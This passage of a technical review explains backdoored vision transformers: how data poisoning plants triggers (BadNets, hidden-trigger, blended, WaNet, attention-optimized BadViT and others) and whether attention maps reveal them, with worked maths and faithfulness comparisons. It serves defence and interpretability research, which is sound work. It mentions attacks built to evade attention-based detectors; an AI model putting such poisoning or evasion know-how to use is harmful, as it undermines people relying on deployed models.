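# Attention concentration on trigger patches in backdoored vision transformers

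## Backdoors, vision transformers and class-token attention

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues trained an image classifier on poisoned data. The classifier labels a photograph of a lighter "lighter", but it labels the same photograph "bee" when a small coloured square is pasted onto it. The square looks nothing like a bee and measures 30 by 30 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, less than 2% of the area.

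This classifier was a vision transformer, a type of neural network that cuts an image into small squares and combines information from them through a mechanism called attention. Subramanya and colleagues computed a heatmap from the network's attention, covered the hottest region with a black patch and ran the image again, and the answer went back to "lighter". If this happens reliably, a defender who has never seen the trigger could find it from attention alone and block it. How reliably it happens depends on the trigger, the training set-up and how the heatmap is built.

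### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Training adjusts an image classifier's weights until its outputs match the labels on the training images, and the classifier can use any feature that predicts a label. If some training images carry the same sticker and the same label, the classifier learns to associate the two. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) did this to a classifier of US street signs. It classified a stop sign with a sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, as a speed-limit sign, while its accuracy on ordinary signs dropped by less than 1%. A customer who tests such a model on held-out images finds nothing wrong, because none of those images contains the trigger.

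Four attacks recur in the evidence. The simplest is BadNets, in which the attacker pastes a visible patch onto some training images and changes their labels to the target class.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) describes an attack that keeps the labels correct and never shows the trigger during training. The attacker alters photographs of bees very slightly, until the features that a network computes from them resemble those of a lighter with the trigger on it. The photographs still look like bees to a person, and they are labeled "bee". The example above used this attack, with 600 altered images (0.05% of the training set).

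*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the blended attack, which lays a faint pattern, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, over the whole image. Each pixel becomes α times the pattern plus (1 − α) times the original. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the whole image with a small, smooth warp, without adding new content, and changes the label. Human testers misjudged 28% of the images in the WaNet test, compared with 7.4% in the test with pasted patches.

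BadNets and the hidden-trigger attack use patch triggers, which sit in one small region. Blended overlays and warps are distributed triggers, which cover the whole image, so it is unclear what it would mean for attention to concentrate on the trigger. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) found that vision transformers process the two types differently internally, and notes that defences based on unusual attention work well only against patch triggers.

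An attention-optimized trigger is a patch whose pixels the attacker has computed so that the model attends to it strongly. BadViT, the attack on vision transformers that Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) designed in *You Are Catching My Attention*, aims to raise attention on the trigger patch. Because the attack is designed to produce heavy attention there, observing it gives little reason to expect the same from an arbitrary patch. The square on the lighter was arbitrary. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the lighter study, describes its triggers as randomly generated squares, not optimized for any particular model.

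Backdoors are usually measured by attack success rate, the percentage of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. For the vision transformer in the lighter study, the rate was 61.4%, averaged over ten pairs of source and target classes. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 79.04%, compared with 79.05% for a model trained on clean data. Unpoisoned models had a success rate of zero, so the square did not cause these misclassifications without the poisoning.

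Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on which images the trigger has to work on. In a 20-class experiment, Saha and colleagues reached a success rate of 69.3% when the trigger had to work on images from one source class, but only 30.7% when it had to work on images of any class.

### From image patches to the class token

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. It takes a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or parts of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. The network cuts the image into equal squares, called image patches, and treats each as a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 image patches. Each patch holds 768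 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours). A linear layer turns these into a vector, and the network adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position.

The network then adds one more token, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image and starts as the same learned vector for every image. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), whose DeiT models share this design, point out in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* that the prediction uses only the class token. Anything in the image that affects the prediction must therefore reach that token through attention, the only operation in the network that moves information between tokens. This is why researchers study where the class token's attention goes when a trigger is present.

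From each token's current vector the network computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To update the class token it compares the class token's query q with the key kᵢ of every token i, which gives a score sᵢ. It then turns the scores into attention weights aᵢ:

sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over all 197 tokens, including the class token. The second formula is the softmax, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights add up to 1, so each weight is the fraction of the class token's attention that goes to token i. The output is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For all tokens at once, the same computation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values.

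A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single head has to average over everything that might be relevant, whereas separate heads can pick up different things at different positions. The layer then combines the heads' outputs, processes each token separately and passes the result to the next layer. ViT-Base, the model in the lighter example, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and the smallest DeiT has 12 layers with 3 heads each.

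ViT-Base produces 144 different sets of class-token attention weights for a single image. Showing the model's attention in one picture therefore requires merging these sets, for example by attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers.

The stack of layers is called the encoder. A final layer, the classification head (unrelated to attention heads), turns the class token's last vector into a score for each class. In the lighter experiment, Subramanya and colleagues trained only the classification head and left the encoder frozen. The encoder computes all the attention weights, so the poisoning cannot have changed them, and any effect the square had on the raw weights was there before the attack. For the same triggered photograph, the clean and backdoored models have identical attention weights and differ only in how they turn the class token's final vector into class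 scores.

### How one patch can take most of the attention

If every image patch had the same score, each would receive 1/196 of the attention, or about 0.5% (ignoring the class token's own small share). Because the softmax exponentiates scores, each extra point multiplies a patch's weight, relative to any other patch, by about 2.7. If 195 image patches score 0, the remaining one needs a score of about 5.3, the natural logarithm of 195, to take half the attention, and about 7.5 to take nine tenths. Only the differences between scores matter, so the same gaps would give the same shares of attention if the other patches all scored 3 or all scored −10.

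However, a 30 by 30 trigger is larger than one image patch. Along each axis, it spans two patches if it starts within the first three pixels of a patch and three otherwise, so it touches 4, 6 or 9 patches in total. If its position is uniformly random, as in the hidden-trigger attack, it touches nine patches 64% of the time, six 32% of the time and four 4% of the time. To draw the same share of attention, several patches with raised scores need a smaller lead over the others than a single patch does. The table gives the share of attention in each case when all the other patches score 0.

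| Score of the trigger patches | Share for one patch | Combined share for nine patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 12% |
| 3 | 9% | 49% |
| 5.3 | 51% | 91% |
| 7.5 | 90% | 99% |

As a baseline, the top row shows that attention spread evenly over the image would put between 2% and 4.6% of its weight on the patches the trigger touches. Attention concentration means a share well above that.

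Attention scores of 5 or 7 would almost never arise by chance if the entries of a query and a key were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Their dot product would then have variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues divide it by √d to bring the standard deviation of the score back to 1. A score of 5.3 would therefore be more than five standard deviations from the mean.

But queries and keys in a trained network are not random. In ViT-Base d is 64, and vectors with entries of that size are about 8 units long. Two such vectors pointing in the same direction have a dot product of about 64 and so a score of about 8, which is past the nine-tenths mark. A patch can therefore dominate a head without any extreme numbers if its key lines up well with the class token's query. A trigger that looks the same in every image is more likely to do this than most image content, at least if it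 always sits in the same place. If its position is random, the grid can cut it in up to 256 different ways, so its patches hold different fragments each time.

A patch that dominates attention does not necessarily decide the prediction. The attention weight determines how much of the patch's value vector reaches the class token, but the effect on the class scores depends on what that vector contains. Averaging attention over heads can also hide a patch that dominates only one head. If one of a layer's twelve heads puts 90% of its attention on a single patch and the other eleven spread theirs evenly across all patches, the average for that patch is about 8%.

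### Convolutional networks as the comparison

Before transformers, image classifiers were almost always convolutional networks, and most backdoor research has studied these networks. A convolutional layer applies small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in the image. As Gu and colleagues explain, each output depends only on a limited region of the previous layer, and all the outputs of one filter form a channel, which maps where some visual feature occurs. Later layers combine channels over larger and larger regions, and the network typically ends by pooling each channel over the whole image. Vision transformers are not restricted to local regions in this way. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers. The class token can therefore take information directly from a sticker in the corner in any layer, while in a convolutional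 network the sticker's influence has to spread outward through successive layers.

Yuan and colleagues argue that this global reach makes vision transformers more sensitive to patch triggers than convolutional networks are. The BadNets success rates reported by Subramanya and colleagues give this some support: 69.6% for ViT-Base, against 63.0% and 52.4% for the convolutional networks VGG16 and ResNet50. However, the gap to VGG16 is modest, and success rates don't show where attention fell. These convolutional networks have no attention weights to inspect, so researchers study them through trigger-sensitive channels or with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Grad-CAM differs from the methods used on attention, so comparing heatmaps between the two types of network is partly a comparison of heatmap methods.

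Three questions remain. The first is whether the class token's attention concentrates on triggers, beyond the few per cent they would receive if attention were spread evenly, and for which kinds of trigger. The second is whether this differs from what convolutional networks do with the same triggers, after accounting for the difference in method. The third is whether a defender can rely on this concentration in a running system. Attention on a clean image also has peaks, usually on the image's subject, and Karayalçin and colleagues point to attacks designed to evade defences that look for outliers in attention maps.

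## How attention maps are computed and what each can show

ViT-Base has 144 sets of attention weights, which researchers combine into a single heatmap in different ways. A trigger can dominate one heatmap but barely show in another built from the same weights. Backdoor studies mostly use four maps: the class token's attention in one layer, attention rollout, a gradient-weighted version of rollout, and Grad-CAM, the usual choice for convolutional networks.

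### Class-token attention in one layer

The simplest map takes the class token's weights in one layer, usually the last, and averages them over the H heads:

mᵢ = (1/H) Σₕ aₕᵢ

Here aₕᵢ is the weight that the class token gives image patch i in head h. Chefer, Gur and Wolf call this raw attention in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020). To draw a map, they leave out the class token's weight on itself, arrange the other weights in the grid of patches (14 by 14 here) and enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image. The trigger's share is the sum of the weights on its patches divided by the sum over all image patches.

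Heads can also be merged by taking their maximum or minimum instead of their average. The public repository vit-explain, titled *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)*, offers all three, and its documentation recommends either the minimum, or the maximum after discarding the weakest weights, over the average. The choice can greatly change how much attention a trigger appears to receive. In the earlier case of a patch that dominates one head of twelve and averages about 8%, the maximum would be 90% and the minimum 0.5%, the same as a patch of empty sky would get if attention were spread evenly.

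A deeper problem with using the last layer is that each token no longer represents only the image patch it started from, because every earlier layer has mixed in information from other tokens. A large weight on the token at the trigger's position is therefore not quite the same as a large weight on the trigger, and some of the trigger's content may have moved to other tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, saw a related effect in a small six-layer text model, whose raw attention was nearly uniform above the third layer, even on sentences the model handled correctly.

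### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed rollout to trace attention back to the input. It starts by averaging the heads in each layer l, which gives a matrix Wₗ whose rows are the tokens receiving information and whose columns are the tokens supplying it. The next step accounts for the residual connection, a shortcut that adds each token's old vector to whatever it has just gathered. If V holds the token vectors, a layer turns V into V + WV, or (W + I)V, where I is the identity matrix. The rows of W + I add up to 2, so halving them restores a sum of 1:

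Aₗ = 0.5Wₗ + 0.5I

Rollout then multiplies the matrices across all L layers:

R = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

The map is the class token's row of R, excluding the token's entry for itself. Each entry sums the weights of all paths by which information could have travelled from an image patch to the class token, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it. Chefer and colleagues omit the halving from the formula, which makes every entry 4,096 times larger over 12 layers but leaves each patch's share of the total unchanged.

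Two layers and three tokens are enough to show how this works. Let the tokens be the class token, one object patch and one trigger patch, with these weights in the first layer (a zero stands for a negligible weight):

| Token receiving information | First-layer weights on class token, object, trigger | After adding the identity and halving |
|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
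| Object patch | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 |
| Trigger patch | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

In the second layer, suppose the class token's weights are 0, 0.8 and 0.2. Adding the identity and halving turns them into 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Multiplying this row by the right-hand column of the table gives:

object: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.34

trigger: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.36

The remaining 0.30 stays with the class token. Excluding the class token, the trigger's share is 0.36/0.70, or 51%, compared with 20% from the last layer alone. Nearly half of the trigger's score (0.16 of 0.36) came through the object patch, which received most of its first-layer information from the trigger.

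The equal split between old vector and new information is a convention, and the result is sensitive to it. Without the identity, the trigger's share in this example would be 84%. In a real network, the balance depends on the two vectors' lengths, which rollout does not measure. Rollout also ignores the value vectors and the processing each token undergoes between attention steps. Chefer and colleagues object that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens and cannot distinguish contributions that support the decision from those that count against it.

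Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the greatest flow from the class token back to each input. In most of their tests it did as well as rollout or slightly better, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so Chefer and colleagues left it out of their image experiments. Rollout has the advantage of a simple baseline. If every layer spread its attention evenly, the trigger's share would equal its fraction of the image patches, so a 30 by 30 trigger would again be expected to receive 2% to 4.6%.

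### Gradient-weighted rollout

Rollout estimates where the class token's information came from, but it gives no indication of which class that information supported. The vit-explain documentation gives this as the reason for its second method, gradient attention rollout. The user picks a class c, and the program computes the gradient of that class's score y_c with respect to every attention weight, that is, how much the score would change if the weight rose slightly. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, averages over heads and sets negative results to zero:

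Gₗ = max(0, (1/H) Σₕ Wₗₕ ⊙ ∂y_c/∂Wₗₕ)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The remaining steps are the same as in rollout, with Gₗ in place of Wₗ: adding the identity, rescaling the rows to sum to 1 and multiplying across layers.

The gradient brings in the value vectors, which the other two attention maps leave out. In the last layer, a head gives the class token the vector o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ. The derivative of y_c with respect to aᵢ is therefore vᵢ · ∂y_c/∂o, and multiplying it by aᵢ gives

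aᵢvᵢ · ∂y_c/∂o

which is approximately what patch i adds to the score of class c through that head. A patch with a large weight and a value vector that does nothing for class c gets a score near zero.

Gradient-weighted rollout also handles indirect paths differently. If the entries of each Gₗ are much smaller than 1, the product of the matrices I + Gₗ is close to I + G₁ + … + G_L. The map is then roughly a sum of one map per layer, and indirect paths, such as the one through the object patch, contribute almost nothing.

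Details of the code can also change the result. Orobix's *vit_explainability*, a public module with the same two methods, by default uses only four layers and sets the lowest 90% of entries in each matrix to zero. For 197 tokens, this leaves about 3,900 of 38,809 entries, or 20 per token on average, so a patch with moderate attention can disappear from the map. The code also appears to match attention with the wrong gradients. It stores the attention matrices from the first layer to the last but the gradients from last to first, because the backward pass reaches them in that order, and then multiplies the two lists item by item. With the default settings, the attention of the seventh layer would be multiplied by the gradient of the twelfth. If nobody has checked the code behind a published gradient rollout, the map could show something other than the formula above.

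### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the feature channels of a convolutional network. Let Fₖᵢ be the value of channel k at position i in the last convolutional layer, and N the number of positions. Grad-CAM first gives each channel one weight, the average gradient of the class score over all positions, and then adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive part:

αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂y_c/∂Fₖᵢ

mᵢ = max(0, Σₖ αₖFₖᵢ)

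Suppose one channel has the value 4 at the trigger and 0 at the object, and another has 1 at the trigger and 3 at the object. If their weights for the target class are 0.5 and −0.2, the trigger scores 1.8 and the object scores 0 (−0.6 before the cut-off). If their weights for the original class are −0.1 and 0.5, the same channel values give the trigger a score of 0.1 and the object 1.5.

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of ResNet50 has a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells, spaced 32 pixels apart, so a trigger of 30 by 30 pixels is about the size of one cell. The attention maps of ViT-Base have four times as many cells. This difference in resolution accounts for some of the difference in sharpness between the two networks' heatmaps.

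Researchers have also adapted Grad-CAM to transformers in more than one way. Chefer and colleagues use the class token's attention in the last layer as the feature map, with the heads as channels. They could not use the encoder's final output because only the class token goes to the classification head, so the gradients for all the other tokens there are zero. Other researchers use the image-patch tokens' vectors as the features. Two papers that both report "Grad-CAM" for a vision transformer may therefore show quite different maps.

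### One set of attention weights, two classes

A model with two heads illustrates how far class-dependent maps can shift while attention stays the same. In head 1 the class token attends mainly to the object, and in head 2 mainly to the trigger. For simplicity, each head has a single gradient for all patches, as in Chefer and colleagues' version of Grad-CAM. The gradients for heads 1 and 2 are 0.1 and 1.0 for the target class, and 1.0 and 0.1 for the original class.

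| Patch | Head 1 | Head 2 | Plain average | Weighted for the target class | Weighted for the original class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Background | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Trigger | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

For the target class, the trigger's score is 0.1 × 0.1 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.81. The scores of all three patches add up to 1.10, so the trigger's share is about 0.74. For the original class, its score is 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18 out of 1.10, a share of about 0.16. The attention weights are the same in both cases, but a reader who saw only the last two columns might conclude that the model's attention had shifted from the object to the trigger.

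Class-token attention and rollout use only the encoder's attention weights. Chefer and colleagues point out that rollout gives the same map for an image regardless of the class being explained. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, note that attention maps do not depend on the task the encoder is later used for. When an attacker poisons only the classification head, as in the lighter experiment, the poisoning cannot change either map.

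A gradient-weighted map can change, and the formula for the class score shows where the change comes from. If z is the class token's final vector, the classification head computes

y_c = w_c · z + b_c

where w_c and b_c are the weights and the offset that it has learned for class c. The gradient of y_c with respect to an attention weight a is then w_c · ∂z/∂a. The second factor belongs to the encoder and stays fixed, while the first is exactly what the poisoned data altered. Grad-CAM can change for the same reason, even though the features it draws on are the same as before. If the attacker trains the whole network on poisoned data, all four maps can change, and a difference in raw attention between the clean and the backdoored model becomes something worth looking for.

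A bright trigger in a gradient-weighted map is evidence that the trigger's patches support the chosen class. It is weaker evidence of attention concentration, since the gradient may account for most of the brightness. Subramanya and colleagues used a gradient-weighted map in the lighter study because plain rollout mixes information from different classes. Such a map is a sensible choice for finding a trigger, but it does not measure how much attention the trigger received.

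The map also depends on the class it is computed for. These programs usually compute it for the class the model predicts. Given the same triggered photograph, a clean model predicts "lighter" and a backdoored one predicts "bee", so their maps differ partly because they are for different classes. A fair comparison would compute the map for "bee" in both models. A defender doesn't know the target class, but can use the predicted class when the attack has succeeded. When the attack has failed, the model still predicts the original class, and the trigger may be as faint as in the last column of the table.

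### Does removing the highlighted patches change the prediction?

Researchers have argued for years over whether attention explains predictions. Abnar and Zuidema, citing work by Jain and Wallace, accept that attention is not the same as explanation, but they agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter that it can still support meaningful interpretations. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, trace much of the criticism to the premise that attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients. Defenders of attention have proposed different tests and argue that it is interpretable under certain conditions. For triggers, the useful question is whether the prediction depends on the patches a map highlights, which is narrower and can be tested by experiment.

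Researchers call an attention map faithful if removing the patches it ranks highest lowers the model's accuracy or confidence the most. The standard check is a deletion test, which removes patches in order from most to least highlighted and records how quickly accuracy or confidence falls.

The original evidence for rollout came from a version of this test on text. Abnar and Zuidema blanked out one word at a time and measured the effect on a small model's choice between a singular and a plural verb, which depends on one or two words. Over 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation between a word's effect and its score was 0.29 for last-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout. The improvement was much smaller in a pretrained sentiment classifier, where they compared the scores with gradients and found correlations of 0.09 for last-layer attention and 0.13 for rollout.

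Chefer and colleagues introduced a competing method that starts from the score of one class and passes it backward through the network, dividing it among each layer's inputs so that the total stays the same. The share that reaches an attention weight is that weight's relevance. The method multiplies relevance by gradient, keeps the positive part, averages over heads and combines the layers as rollout does. In their deletion tests with ViT-Base on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, it did best, with rollout fairly close behind.

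Their later method drops the relevance step. *LeGrad* (2024) describes it as weighting attention by its gradient and multiplying across layers, which makes it nearly the same as gradient-weighted rollout. Several papers test it under the names Transformer-MM, TransMM or GenAtt. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers* (Sula, 2026) still counts it among the strongest methods, although adding features from a second network raised its faithfulness scores.

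Wu and colleagues criticise the deletion test because it removes patches cumulatively. The later patches are removed from an image that is already badly degraded, so the test can't isolate their effects. In one example, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9, even when the ranking came from a random map. Over whole datasets, standard scores sometimes ranked random maps above actual attribution methods. Their alternative, SaCo, divides the pixels into ten groups by brightness on the map and removes one group at a time. For every pair of groups, it adds the difference in brightness if the brighter group affected the prediction at least as much as the other, and subtracts it if not. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a random map scores about 0.

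Two further comparisons cover newer models and a different kind of image. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) ran deletion tests on seven large vision transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested a classifier of breast MRI scans, and removed patches by excluding them from the attention computation instead of painting over them. The table lists the main results. Scores in different columns are on different scales, and the gradient-weighted results from Wu and colleagues and from *LibraGrad* are for Chefer and colleagues' later method.

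| Map | Chefer and colleagues, deletion (lower is better) | Wu and colleagues, SaCo (higher is better) | Mehri and colleagues, deletion (higher is better) | Poolpol and colleagues, deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | about 0 | 25.4 | 0.51 |
| Class-token attention, one layer | 24.0 | 0.18 | 42.6 | 0.41 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 0.25 | 31.3 | 0.41 |
| Grad-CAM or a variant | 34.1 | 0.11 | 39.8 | 0.34 |
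| Gradient-weighted rollout | – | 0.46 | 48.7 | 0.34 |
| Relevance method | 17.0 | 0.39 | – | – |

Gradients help in each of the last three columns. Wu and colleagues tested the effects of adding gradients and combining layers separately. Adding gradients to last-layer attention raised its score from 0.18 to 0.38, while combining layers without gradients raised it only to 0.25. But gradients help on average, not on every model. On EVA2-S, one of seven models, Mehri and colleagues found that Chefer's gradient-weighted method scored 40.7, well below the 50.8 of raw attention. They argue that ordinary gradients in transformers are distorted, mainly by the layers that normalize each token's vector. Their correction changes how gradients pass backward without changing the model's predictions. A general gradient method with this correction averaged 64.2, more than any attention map.

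Whether rollout improves on a single layer of attention is much less clear. It did better for Chefer and colleagues and for Wu and colleagues, made no real difference on the MRI scans, and did clearly worse for Mehri and colleagues, who found it barely better than random on three of their models. Model size does not explain the conflict, because Mehri and colleagues also tested ViT-Base on ImageNet, where rollout again did worse, scoring 35.4 against 44.6 for a single layer. Differences in the trained weights or in how patches were covered could explain it.

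Grad-CAM's ranking varies even more. It does badly in the tests by Wu and colleagues, who followed Chefer's adaptation, but ties for first on the MRI scans. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) found it ahead of gradient-weighted rollout on four transformer architectures and two medical datasets. The different adaptations of Grad-CAM probably explain part of the variation, though the images and models differ too.

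Poolpol and colleagues also tested how much of the gradient methods' advantage comes from targeting a specific class. They averaged each method's maps over all three diagnoses, using the absolute size of the gradients. Gradient-weighted rollout went from 0.34 to 0.41, level with plain rollout, and Grad-CAM went to 0.48, not far from random. The result comes from a single model that was right on only 57% of test scans, but like the two-head example, it suggests that gradient-weighted maps are better mainly because they are specific to a class.

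In a deletion test, the way patches are removed can affect the score as much as the choice of map. When Poolpol and colleagues painted patches black, every method scored between 0.35 and 0.36, and so did random removal. When they excluded the patches from attention instead, the scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.51. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tried nine kinds of replacement on a vision transformer and concluded that deletion scores depend too heavily on the replacement to be reliable. The black patch in the lighter example is a single-step deletion test, so it may be unreliable for the same reason.

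Deletion scores are also hard to compare across architectures. A lower score is meant to indicate a more faithful map, but one network may lose confidence faster than another regardless of which pixels are removed first. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports that a small vision transformer with rollout had less than half the deletion score of two families of convolutional network. Further tests with Grad-CAM and last-layer attention on the same transformer suggested that the choice of map accounted for part of the gap.

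The most informative result for triggers may come from tests on images with two classes of object. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) measured faithfulness as the difference in results between removing the least important patches first and removing the most important first. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27 and three class-specific methods scored 0.34 to 0.38. On two-class images from VOC, rollout fell to 0.15 while the others rose to between 0.40 and 0.46, and results on COCO images were similar. A triggered photograph also contains evidence for two classes, such as a lighter and the trigger square that the model associates with "bee", so a map that cannot separate them may highlight either one.

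## How much attention different triggers draw

The most direct test for attention concentration is to run the same image through a backdoored model with and without the trigger and compare the attention maps. Researchers who did this found results ranging from almost no change to most of the attention going to the trigger. The result depends largely on whether the attacker designed the trigger to attract attention and on how the researchers measured attention.

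### A white square inside one image patch or across four

Before designing BadViT, Yuan and colleagues tested ordinary triggers on DeiT-T, the smallest DeiT. They put a trigger on 10% of the ImageNet training images, relabeled those images as the target class and trained the model for one more pass through the data. One trigger was a white square of 16 by 16 pixels that exactly filled the top-left image patch. They also tested the same square moved 8 pixels right and down, so that it covered a quarter of each of four patches. A third trigger was a faint picture of Hello Kitty laid over the whole image.

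In attention maps averaged over all layers, the square that filled one patch made that patch clearly brighter, but the straddling square and the overlay barely changed the map. The attack success rates follow a different pattern. The table gives them in per cent for two sizes of DeiT and two convolutional networks. The overlay strength listed is the one used in training; at test time it was always 20%.

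| Trigger | DeiT-T | DeiT-S | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square filling one patch | 96.29 | 96.30 | 91.53 | 94.08 |
| White square straddling four patches | 91.07 | 94.04 | 92.43 | 94.58 |
| Overlay, 2% strength | 21.21 | 21.64 | 94.83 | 94.73 |
| Overlay, 4% strength | 91.48 | 94.81 | 99.22 | 99.89 |

In DeiT-T, the straddling square worked on 91% of images even though the attention map barely changed, so a backdoor can succeed without visibly concentrating attention. The overlay may be a second example, since it worked about as often at 4% strength. But Yuan and colleagues do not state whether their overlay map comes from the model trained at 4% strength or the one trained at 2%, in which the attack mostly failed.

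Moving the square lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points in DeiT-T and 2 points in DeiT-S. It slightly raised the rate in both ResNets, which do not cut the image into patches, so the new position is probably not harder in itself. The drop more likely occurs because a square that fills a whole patch makes that patch identical in every image, while a straddling square covers only a quarter of each of four patches and the photograph fills the rest. The keys of those four patches then vary from image to image, which makes it harder for any one query to match them consistently.

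Yuan and colleagues show example attention maps but do not report the trigger's share of attention. Averaging over DeiT-T's 36 heads could hide a trigger that dominates attention in only one head. Yuan and colleagues also define a patch's attention score as the average attention it receives from all patches, so the maps may not show what the class token attends to.

### Triggers designed to attract attention

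Attention-optimized triggers produce a much clearer shift. BadViT's trigger is optimized to raise the attention on its patch in every layer. Yuan and colleagues placed it in the top-left patch, where attention doesn't usually peak on a clean photograph, and the maps show attention concentrating there. The same trigger shifted attention on images from three other datasets.

The optimized trigger also needed fewer poisoned images. With 2% of the training images poisoned, its success rate in DeiT-T was 100%, compared with 94% for the white square. With 1% poisoned, it still reached 100%, while the white square fell to 0.02%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the advantage to attention, and a trigger that makes up more of what the class token gathers should be easier to learn from few examples. But the optimized trigger is also more unusual than a white square, which could look like overexposed sky,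 and that alone might make it easier to learn.

Heavy attention to the trigger is not enough to cause the misclassification. Before any poisoning, DeiT-T assigned only 0.02% of images with the optimized trigger to the target class, so it still had to learn to associate the trigger with that class.

Wang, Wang and Jing (2025), in *Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, put numbers on the difference between ordinary and optimized triggers. They measured how much several attacks changed the attention maps of DeiT-Base, a larger DeiT, on ImageNet. For each image, they added up the absolute changes in attention over all the patches, and then averaged over the images:

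C = average over images of Σⱼ |bⱼ − cⱼ|

Here bⱼ is the attention on patch j with the trigger present, and cⱼ is the attention on the same patch in the clean image. If each map sums to 1, the total gain across patches equals the total loss. C includes both, so half of C is the share of attention that moved. For example, if a trigger patch rises from 1% to 26% and the other patches each lose a little, 25 points in total, C is 0.5.

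Wang and colleagues do not say whether their maps sum to 1, or which type of map they used for this measurement. The last column of the table is correct only if the maps sum to 1.

| Attack | Type of trigger | Attention change C | Share of attention moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Slight warp of the whole image | 0.011 | 0.6% |
| BadNets | Ordinary patch | 0.091 | 5% |
| TrojViT | Attention-optimized | 0.399 | 20% |
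| BadViT (less visible version) | Attention-optimized | 0.417 | 21% |
| DBIA | Attention-optimized | 0.503 | 25% |

Like BadViT, TrojViT and DBIA attack vision transformers with triggers designed to draw as much attention as possible. All three changed the attention maps four to six times as much as BadNets did. The attacks also differ in trigger size and in how they alter the model, so designing the trigger to draw attention may not account for the whole gap.

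The share of attention that moved is an upper limit on what the trigger gained, because it also includes attention that shifted between other patches. With BadNets, the trigger gained at most about 5 percentage points on average. Even a gain this small could concentrate attention strongly on one patch. An evenly spread map gives each patch only 0.5%, so a trigger that filled one patch and received all the attention that moved would end up with about ten times its even share.

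WaNet's place at the bottom of the table depends on the measure. When Wang and colleagues compared the maps by image similarity instead, WaNet changed them more than BadNets did.

### Higher shares on small images

Other researchers have found far more attention on ordinary patch triggers. Weng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AtPatch*, used BadNets on a vision transformer trained on MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits. In 100 images on which the attack succeeded, the trigger received an average of 71% of the attention, compared with a gain of at most about 5 percentage points for BadNets on ImageNet.

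The two figures measure different things. Weng and colleagues averaged the attention weights on the trigger from all tokens, not just the class token, and included only images on which the attack had worked. The images also affect the figures, because an ImageNet photograph has much more detail that can draw attention away from the trigger than a digit on an empty background does.

Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers*, trained 600 vision transformers on MNIST and 600 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Half of the models in each group had a backdoor, also called a Trojan. The triggers were shapes such as a star or a plus sign, 3 or 5 pixels wide, always in the same place.

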